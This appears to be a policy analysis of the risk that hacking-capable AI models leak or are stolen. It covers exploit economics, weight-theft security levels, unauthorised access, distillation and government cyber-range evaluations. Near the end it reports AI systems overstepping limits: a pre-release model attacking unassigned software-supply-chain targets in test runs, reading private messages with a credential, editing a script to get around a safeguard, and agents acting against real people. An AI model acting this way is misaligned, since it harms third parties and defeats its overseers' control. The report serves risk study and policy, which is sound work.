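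Prices support this, since brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, whereas the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes data typically sells for about $1,000. History also suggests that many people would release worms if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers repeatedly launched worms that reached hundreds of thousands or millions of machines, sometimes just to show off. These attacks became rare after Microsoft and other companies improved their security. In 2017, an unknown author used seven of the leaked NSA tools to build another worm, EternalRocks, but gave it no destructive component and shut it down after the press noticed.

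The same history suggests that attackers need more than an exploit. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet states built both destructive worms, and the North Korean one was full of mistakes. If the exploit had been the only obstacle, we would expect at least one of the many willing individuals to have used it before most people installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining work takes skill, but add that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

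The argument is harder to make for Russia, which Halstead and Righetti think could probably make elite exploits already. They suggest that states normally save such exploits for spying, since using one in a worm reveals it. The leaked exploits no longer had much value as secrets, so Russia had less reason to hold them back. If this explanation is right, the leak made Russia more willing to release a worm, whereas it may have made North Korea more able to. A leaked model could have both effects, because it could help a state produce new exploits easily, and the state would then have less reason to save them.

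### What happens if AI removes the bottleneck

To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier models enable a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to make an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assume the models are open-weight and have no safeguards, which is roughly what the world would face if a thief published a stolen model.

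Their calculation divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, they multiply the probability that it could launch a data-destroying worm in a given year by the probability that at least one member would be willing to. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), which avoids counting a year twice when two classes attack. Multiplying this probability by the likely damage gives the expected annual cost. For example, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected cost of $2 billion a year.

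Some of the inputs come from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round in summer 2025, but only four of the experts took part in the second round that winter. The table lists Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, then the second-round medians for the experts and superforecasters. All the estimates assume no further progress in AI.

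| Class of attacker | At least one is willing to release a worm | A given attacker can make an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Individual professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State team of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

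The strongest states can make the exploit for a worm but usually have good reasons not to release one, and the people most likely to release one can't make the exploit. In this model, AI would be dangerous mainly because it could help people who already want to release a worm make the exploit. Estimates for the middle of the table vary much more, with those of a ten-person team's willingness ranging from 4 to 90 percent.

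When respondents assumed the hypothetical test result, the experts' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose from about 12 percent to 41 percent, and the superforecasters' rose from about 5 percent to 15 percent. The experts' median estimate of total damage for the year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausibly high, because past attacks imply an average of about $1 billion a year. They put more weight on their five-class model, in which AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

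All of these numbers are fragile. A median of four or eight experts' estimates can change a lot when one expert changes their mind. The historical average is based on two attacks that both used exploits from the same leak, so it might be better to count them as one event.

Halstead and Righetti report that the median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. They now consider these forecasts conservative because of Claude Mythos. Anthropic reported that Mythos produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, whereas an earlier model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. No exploit that Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite one. The closest gave full control of a remote machine without any action by its user, but only on FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify.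 Anthropic's specialists obtained these results with a great deal of computing power, so the results do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do. Halstead and Righetti conclude that it is difficult to rule out that an open-weight version of a model like Mythos, without safeguards, would pass their test.

They also asked whether it would reduce the risk to keep the model on the developer's machines with safeguards, or to give selected defenders a four-month head start before publishing it. The median respondent in each group thought that both measures would help. But many worried that skilled attackers would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

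### How far a leaked model resembles a leaked exploit

EternalBlue became much less useful as people installed a single update. Someone with a leaked model could look for another flaw, and each new patch might help them by showing where the old flaw was. Anthropic reported that Mythos produced an exploit for a newly disclosed Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 percent of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months, which would leave plenty of time for an attack. A worm could also carry a model that chooses its methods as it spreads. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) describes a University of Toronto prototype that can reportedly target any known flaw. One of the researchers told Scientific American that such a worm can learn.

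The patch did not fully stop NotPetya either, which reduces the contrast with 2017. Once inside a network, the worm could steal passwords from one computer and use them to enter patched ones.

A model needs far more computing power than an exploit, which should slow down any worm that carries one. Digital Watch's *Study warns of self-replicating AI malware using real-time reasoning* reports that the test worm ran its models on the machines it had infected, but took several days to spread across a simulated network. WannaCry reached 230,000 real computers in seven hours. An attacker could avoid this limitation by keeping the model on their own computers, using it to write an exploit, and releasing an ordinary worm. Halstead and Righetti base their estimates on worms of that kind, which cannot rewrite themselves after release. The need for computing power therefore limits who can run a leaked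 model more than how fast the resulting worms spread.

Defenders can use models as well. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to increase the risk for the first two weeks to three months after its release, because people would find flaws and write patches faster than users install them. After that, the effect is unclear. Software companies can use the same models to remove flaws before selling a product, and the benefits might start to appear after six to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones.

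In 2017 defenders also got a warning, because the NSA knew which flaws its stolen tools exploited and could report them to Microsoft before the public leak. A developer that discovered its model had been stolen could use its own copy to search for flaws, but it would not have a complete list of what the thieves might find. If it did not discover the theft, defenders would get no warning.

The comparison is least certain when it comes to blame. In 2017, states built the leaked tools into two worms, so the victims had governments to accuse. If AI gives thousands of individuals the same ability, many of the new attackers may have no state behind them, and victims may have no government to retaliate against. But the state behind NotPetya tried to pass for a criminal gang by adding a fake ransom demand. That disguise would be more convincing if criminals were releasing similar worms, and governments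 would also be more likely to suspect a rival state of an attack that criminals had carried out.

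## How models have leaked, been stolen or been released

The NSA lost its hacking tools even though guarding secrets is part of its job. AI companies started as commercial technology firms, and they have to protect models that customers around the world use every day. There is still no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading hacking-capable model. But people have leaked the weights of earlier models, outsiders have used a restricted model without permission, and companies have accused rivals of copying their models.

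### Theft

The usual framework for assessing this danger comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees and staging an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They also described what a company would need to do to stop each of five increasingly capable classes of attacker.

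| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it requires | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Login checks that need more than a password | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
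| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world | 8 |

Levels 4 and 5 both concern theft by states, but level 5 assumes the state wants the model more. The top countries can mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders believe their country's future depends on stealing Agent-2, so even level 4 security might not have stopped them. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that any attempt would probably need help from national security agencies.

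The levels are rough. Some of RAND's specialists thought the level 3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Meeting a level also means only that a defence will probably stop an attack, and attackers can try repeatedly. If a company had a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of stopping each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent.

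On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people whom the Financial Times did not name. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies "below" level 3, which is closer to Rosen's view. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the government should require the companies to do much more.

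In replies summarised in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI says that protecting its models is a core priority and that it has many layers of defence, some of which use AI. Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, and calls the problem a matter of national security that companies and governments have to solve together. Neither company disputes the rating in Newsit's summary. The assessments measure how well the companies could resist an attack. As newmoney's *Financial Times* points out, they do not show that anyone has stolen a model.

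Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August 2026 risk report, which describes protections at "AI Safety Level 3" on the company's own scale, not RAND's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, says these protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can stop such attackers. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so the admission is consistent with Rosen's judgment that the company has not fully reached that level. It is also better evidence than two anonymous sources, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

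The same report lists ten controls on the weights, including a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. OpenAI's measures are known mainly from press reports. According to a July 2025 account relayed by Babel's *FT*, OpenAI keeps much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet, checks fingerprints at some doors and blocks outgoing connections unless someone has approved them. Some of these measures resemble those in RAND's upper levels. They may not have raised the company's overall rating because, in RAND's view, strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

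Large weights are easier to defend because they take longer to copy. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy an eight-terabyte model in about 18 hours, but a limit of ten gigabytes a day on outgoing data would stretch that to more than two years. RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The limits also can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, which is why RAND's level 4 bans devices near the weights.

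It is not known whether any state has already stolen a leading AI model. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI companies. He bases this on a long record of Chinese attempts to steal intellectual property, including from firms that build leading models. That record is good evidence of motive and effort, but not of a successful theft. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of had never become public. The same absence is much stronger evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it, because a public copy would be hard to miss. Scenarios in which a spy agency keeps a stolen model secret are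 therefore harder to rule out than those in which criminals everywhere suddenly have it.

The danger may also be growing. Rosen says that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees near the weights, all of which could slow development. Arnold notes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes easier ways to get at a model's abilities. The NSA warned in the week of the Financial Times story that unspecified discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, although not an immediate one. That gives foreign intelligence services another reason to want the models, even if they have no interest in attacking power grids.

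### Leaks by people who had permission

RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public message board. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The second case is arguable because Mistral said the model was old.

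Outsiders already had permission to hold both companies' weights, so it took only one recipient to leak them, and nobody had to break into either company. RAND's framework accordingly treats a copy that another organisation runs on its own machines as one of the places a developer has to protect. Giving partners early access to a hacking-capable model over the internet carries much less of this risk, because they have no weights to pass on.

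No state accused another over these leaks, and no large cyberattack followed. But neither model could carry out an intrusion by itself, so these cases are weak evidence about what a future leak would do. In July 2023, within five months of releasing LLaMA with restricted access to its weights, Meta published the weights of its successor for almost anyone to download. A leak that looks like a turning point at the time might matter less in the long run than what companies choose to publish.

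### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That month, an outsider told the company that people were using some of its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), relying on the August risk report, attributes the access to a few contractors at companies that Anthropic pays to label data and rate its models' answers. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

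Anthropic says it contained the access within 90 minutes of discovering it and closed the route the same day. It also says the contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and did not breach its main networks. All of this comes from the company, which has an interest in playing down the incident, but the same report discloses several more embarrassing failures. The contractors apparently went beyond their assigned work, and nothing in the published account suggests that they attacked anyone or worked for a state.

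The shutdown was quick because the model was still running on machines that Anthropic controlled. But the 90 minutes were counted only from when someone told Anthropic, and a user with worse intentions could have done a lot of harm in two weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) worries most that the contractors could have collected the model's answers to train another model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks the risk was low.

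A state might also get access without hacking, through contractors. Roughly 50,000 people had accounts on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors who employed them did the vetting. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The company was writing about biological weapons, because its filters for those had been off on the platforms, but agents of an intelligence service seeking to use an unreleased model could have applied for the same jobs.

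### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Most unauthorised access involves ordinary products. In September 2026 the Financial Times, as relayed by LB.ua, reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, had described a sharp rise in "LLM-jacking" that year. Criminals sell stolen accounts for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 percent off. The developers look for stolen accounts and close them, so some sellers promise a free replacement.

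The buyer of a stolen account gets the model with its safeguards still in place, and the developer can read what the buyer is doing. Anthropic claims that the hacking safeguards on its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the company identified and disrupted a series of operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists used Claude for hacking. These users evidently found Claude useful even with its safeguards.

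Hultquist's second form of LLM-jacking is more relevant to a leak. Criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' rented servers and install their own models, so that the victim pays for the computing. One such group was a Chinese espionage team that had previously attacked the United States. A group with stolen weights could run them the same way. This would save money and make it harder to assign blame for an attack, because investigators who traced the attack back to the model would first reach an innocent company, possibly in a third country.

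Models can also reach outside systems without an unauthorised user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three incidents in which Claude models under test got into real computers, though their weights stayed where they were.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers to many questions. Anthropic calls this a distillation attack when someone does it systematically and gets around controls, such as a ban on users in certain countries. It counts an attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the attacker's model shows a real improvement in areas Anthropic considers high-risk, including hacking.

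OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of improperly copying its models in this way after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, among the companies it accuses of copying Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and their accusations do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Lambert, whose argument about running costs appears below, thinks distillation gives open-weight models some help in keeping up on well-known tests, though not necessarily much.

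Anthropic tries to make its transcripts less useful for training imitations of its models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewrites the main model's remarks between actions. In the company's tests, other models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Its report describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

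A distilled copy, trained on the original model's answers, is probably worse than the original, but it can have the dangerous skills without the safeguards, and its new owner can publish it. A state also has weaker grounds for accusing another state over distillation than over a break-in, because the copier may have paid for every answer and outsiders may be unable to show whether the copier's government knew.

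### How soon open-weight models catch up

A capability can become public without theft or copying if another developer trains a model that has it and publishes the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Lambert puts it at six to 18 months for capabilities in general.

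Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. Lambert's range would put it between October 2026 and October 2027. The ai.rud.is blogger wrote in August that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was already as capable as Mythos 5. He presents this as his opinion and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

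The estimates could be too short for this purpose, because most of them compare scores on standard tests. Lambert thinks open-weight models keep pace better on such tests than on long, varied tasks where a model has to cope with surprises. An intrusion is one of these longer tasks. He also points out that the largest open-weight models have about one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while outsiders estimate that leading closed models have three to five trillion. But he expects open-weight models to stay closer in coding than in other areas, because so much code is public, and he guesses that most of Mythos's hacking ability comes from being extremely good at code. He says he doesn't know how much specialist knowledge Anthropic added.

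A lag measured from a model's announcement also leaves out the months in which only its developer had it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it intends to keep for internal use. A spy who stole such a model would keep an advantage over the public for longer than the published lags imply.

Theft of a leading model changes less when open-weight models are close behind. If they catch up in six months, a thief who needs a month to get a stolen model working has about five months before its abilities are freely available. A scenario in which a stolen model causes a crisis two years later needs further explanation, such as a series of thefts or a model that remains far ahead. The short lag also makes it less useful to concentrate on theft, because perfect security at every American company would delay the spread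 of a given hacking ability by only a few months, unless developers of open-weight models also decided to withhold it.

When a developer publishes a model, everyone knows who built it and how it got out, so no government can accuse another of stealing it. But an attack using the model would be harder to attribute, because investigators would have to consider every group with the means to run it. A stolen model that only one intelligence service possessed would implicate that service if investigators recognised it.

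### What it takes to run the weights

RAND and Lambert disagree about how much else someone with a model's weights needs in order to use them. RAND describes unrestricted misuse as "eminently feasible" with only two further requirements. One is the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, which a thief might work out from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for 2024 models.

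In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects the week Anthropic announced the model, Lambert responds to people who wanted to restrict open-weight models in case one reached the same level. He thinks they treat the weights as the whole system. A working hacking agent also needs many specialised processors and software that connects the model to its tools, and Anthropic has probably built special software for Mythos that nobody outside the company has seen. Lambert guesses that a model of Mythos's size, perhaps eight trillion parameters, would need on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would cost roughly $10,000 a day to run, and might still be slow. He stresses that these guesses are too rough to base policy on.

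The two cost estimates are compatible because RAND's is the cost per task on machines that are always busy, while Lambert's is the cost of having the machines at all. At RAND's price, $10,000 would buy two billion tokens, far more than one hacker could use in a day. The obstacle for small users is therefore the minimum size of the installation. That obstacle shrinks if one group runs the model and sells access to many others, as in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, or if people find ways to compress the model to fit on fewer chips.

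A year at Lambert's rate would cost about $3.7 million, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for a single elite exploit. This is a small expense for any state with a serious hacking programme. A successful ransomware gang could probably afford it too, but would need to be confident of earning the money back, since WannaCry's ransom payments would have covered less than a month. A hobbyist could not afford it, and would struggle to rent that many chips without a cloud company noticing. Using hijacked servers could reduce the cost, but a company is more likely to notice if 100 of its high-end processors are hijacked than if one is.

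Running a stolen model also takes different skills from traditional hacking. The Anthropic engineers who got working exploits from Mythos overnight were using an installation that other people had built and maintained. Someone with stolen weights would need engineers who can run a very large model across many processors and connect it to suitable tools. Countries with their own AI companies have plenty of such engineers. A criminal gang would have to recruit them, and so might a small state with good hackers but no AI industry.

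Lambert concludes that a model like Mythos would make the best attackers better but would not give unskilled people a powerful weapon. This seems right for the first months after a leak. It is less reassuring about international conflict than about crime in general, because the groups that can most easily run the model are states and the gangs some of them tolerate. Victims are also most likely to treat attacks by these groups as acts of a government.

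### The dispute over restricted release

Instead of publishing Mythos Preview, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to The Next Web, the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. RAND counted just under 30,000 critical flaws reported in the decade before 2024. The two counts may use different standards for "critical", but even a tenth of the Glasswing figure would be about four times the monthly average in RAND's count. The flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

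The case for this approach depends on whether defenders can use the head start before others catch up. Halstead and Righetti expect that writing patches and getting most users to install them will take between two weeks and three months, so a lag of four to seven months leaves enough time. It may not be long enough for the slower benefit they describe, new products with fewer flaws. Hospitals and water companies with equipment that nobody updates gain little from either patches or better new products.

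Anthropic has continued the policy with its next generation of models. Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Glasswing, while the public gets Fable 5, which has the same weights behind a broader set of filters. This gives customers most of the benefits and keeps the hacking ability in fewer hands, but only as long as nobody steals the weights, because anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

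Lambert objects that the world would be relying "fully on a single private company" to judge the security of infrastructure that everyone uses. Outsiders cannot easily check how dangerous Mythos is or how much Glasswing has helped. If similar open-weight models existed, independent researchers could measure the danger, and organisations that Anthropic didn't invite could adapt the models to test their own software. He adds that if America banned open-weight models, another country would take the lead in them. His argument is strongest for models somewhat less capable than Mythos, and he accepts that publishing a text model above some level of hacking ability might be hard to defend.

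A foreign government has a further reason to object. Arnold warns that if China built highly advanced AI first, it could gain military and economic superiority over everyone else, and officials in Beijing can apply the same reasoning to the United States. They see an American company with a long list of software flaws, many not yet fixed, and a model that can break into most software. They might respond by trying to steal the model, speeding up their own, or keeping the next Chinese one secret, as in the third of ChinaTalk's paths. Any of these would increase suspicion between the two countries before any attack took place.

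Glasswing also protects foreigners to some extent, since a patch for widely used software works as well in China as in the United States. But this would reassure Chinese officials only if they believed that Anthropic reports every important flaw to the software's maker and that American intelligence agencies do not get to use it first. The NSA kept EternalBlue for at least five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited.

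## Laboratory tests of autonomous attack and self-copying

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards, so the most relevant tests for a leak are those in which researchers switch the safeguards off and tell the model to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several such tests.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

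A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network and didn't finish, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

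The rise from three successes to six could be luck. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of finishing three or fewer of ten attempts, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

Both ranges were easy targets in some ways. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access.

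### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and protections such as encrypted internal traffic and automated security software. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research section, without instructions on how to do it, and didn't plant a route for the model to find.

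On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These samples are small too, but a model with a 75 percent success rate would have only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

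Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a thousand attempts would cost less than a fifth of what brokers pay for the least expensive elite exploits. These are the prices customers pay, though, and someone with stolen weights would first need machines to run the model.

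A mistake in the set-up made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines, though the models still had no login details. AISI had also turned off some of Windows's built-in protection, and no security team, human or AI, was responding to the intrusion. However, the network had no old equipment or careless employees to exploit.

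Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, though he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

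Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that an open-weight model matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but on the longer ranges it matched only one from November 2025. This supports Lambert's view that open-weight models keep up less well on long tasks. The lag measured on short tasks could therefore be misleading for scenarios that need a complete intrusion.

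### The trend in task length

AISI uses a separate set of narrower tasks to measure progress over time. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

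The measurements become unreliable at the top of the scale. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text the models could process, which makes the results comparable but means they understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

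The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from tests of ordinary programming by METR, a research non-profit. But a model that can do 20-hour tasks does not necessarily cause twice as much damage as one that can do 10-hour tasks. The trend is evidence for the capability link in the scenario, while the later links depend on what the model attacks and who is defending it.

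### OpenAI's Critical rating

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the High level. According to SecurityWeek, a model can reach Critical either by building zero-day exploits against well-defended real systems without human help or by carrying out whole attacks from a broad goal.

OpenAI's *path to astra* describes some of the evidence. Astra produced an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These are serious abilities, but neither result, as described, is an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense, because the first needs somebody or something to open the file and the second needs existing access to the machine. A model can therefore be Critical without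 having shown it can make the kind of exploit behind WannaCry.

An outside test supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges and 30 percent on the medium ones, but it solved none in the hardest category.

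### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI says its safeguards have to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. AISI tested for such unauthorised actions in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install, as Russia did with Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. The targets in AISI's simulation were simulated maintainers of open source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

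Astra did better than Sol in a different simulation that Socket describes. Across 54,218 tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's included using a password-like credential to read private messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. The two results are compatible because a hacking assignment gives a model the tools to attack and more reason to do so than most tasks do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

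AISI measured the 29.2 percent rate in a situation it designed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in use. The result shows that keeping a model to its assigned target is an unsolved problem, which makes Steinhardt's story of a government weapon that exceeds its limits somewhat more plausible. An intelligence service might order an intrusion into one ministry and find that its model had tampered with software used in 50 countries. The victims would have good evidence of who ran the model and no reason to believe that the service had ordered only the first intrusion.

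The agent may also act outside the simulation. AISI has disclosed that agents acted against real people during an exercise of 122 runs with seven models.

### From a test to serious damage

None of these ranges contains a real power station or water plant. Cooling Tower comes closest, but reaching its simulated control system doesn't show that a model could do lasting damage to a real one. The results are strong evidence that models can get into networks, but much weaker evidence that they can do the kind of physical damage that might start a war.

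Failure also has no consequences in a laboratory. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, and attempts on ten similar companies are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one. That would suit a criminal gang that doesn't much care which company it extorts. A state that wants to disable one electricity grid can't count on repeated attempts, because a failed attempt may alert the operator, who can then disconnect systems and call in help. Laboratory success rates are therefore a better guide to how many ordinary organisations a leaked model could harm than to its chances against a single important target.

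The tests also understate the danger because a skilled person could steer the model when it gets stuck, or give it better tools and more time. AISI did not measure how much Astra could help a human attacker, and it thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the Zero Energy runs.

### What small public models can find

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that the model's ability to find flaws was less exclusive than it seemed. AISLE gave small, publicly available models pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and several spotted them. If cheap models can already do this, leaking an expensive one would change less than people fear.

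The reply is that AISLE had done much of the work of finding the flaws by choosing which code to show. Mythos Preview had to find them in large programs where almost all the code was harmless, and exploiting a flaw takes much more than spotting it. Software could do part of the searching by feeding a small model one piece of code at a time, but someone would have to check many false alarms.

Both sides may be right, since small models may be good enough to help a specialist look for flaws, while only the strongest can yet complete a long intrusion alone. The Zero Energy results fit this view, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model, failed every time. If this view is right, a leak would matter most to attackers who lack specialists.

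### The warning about encryption

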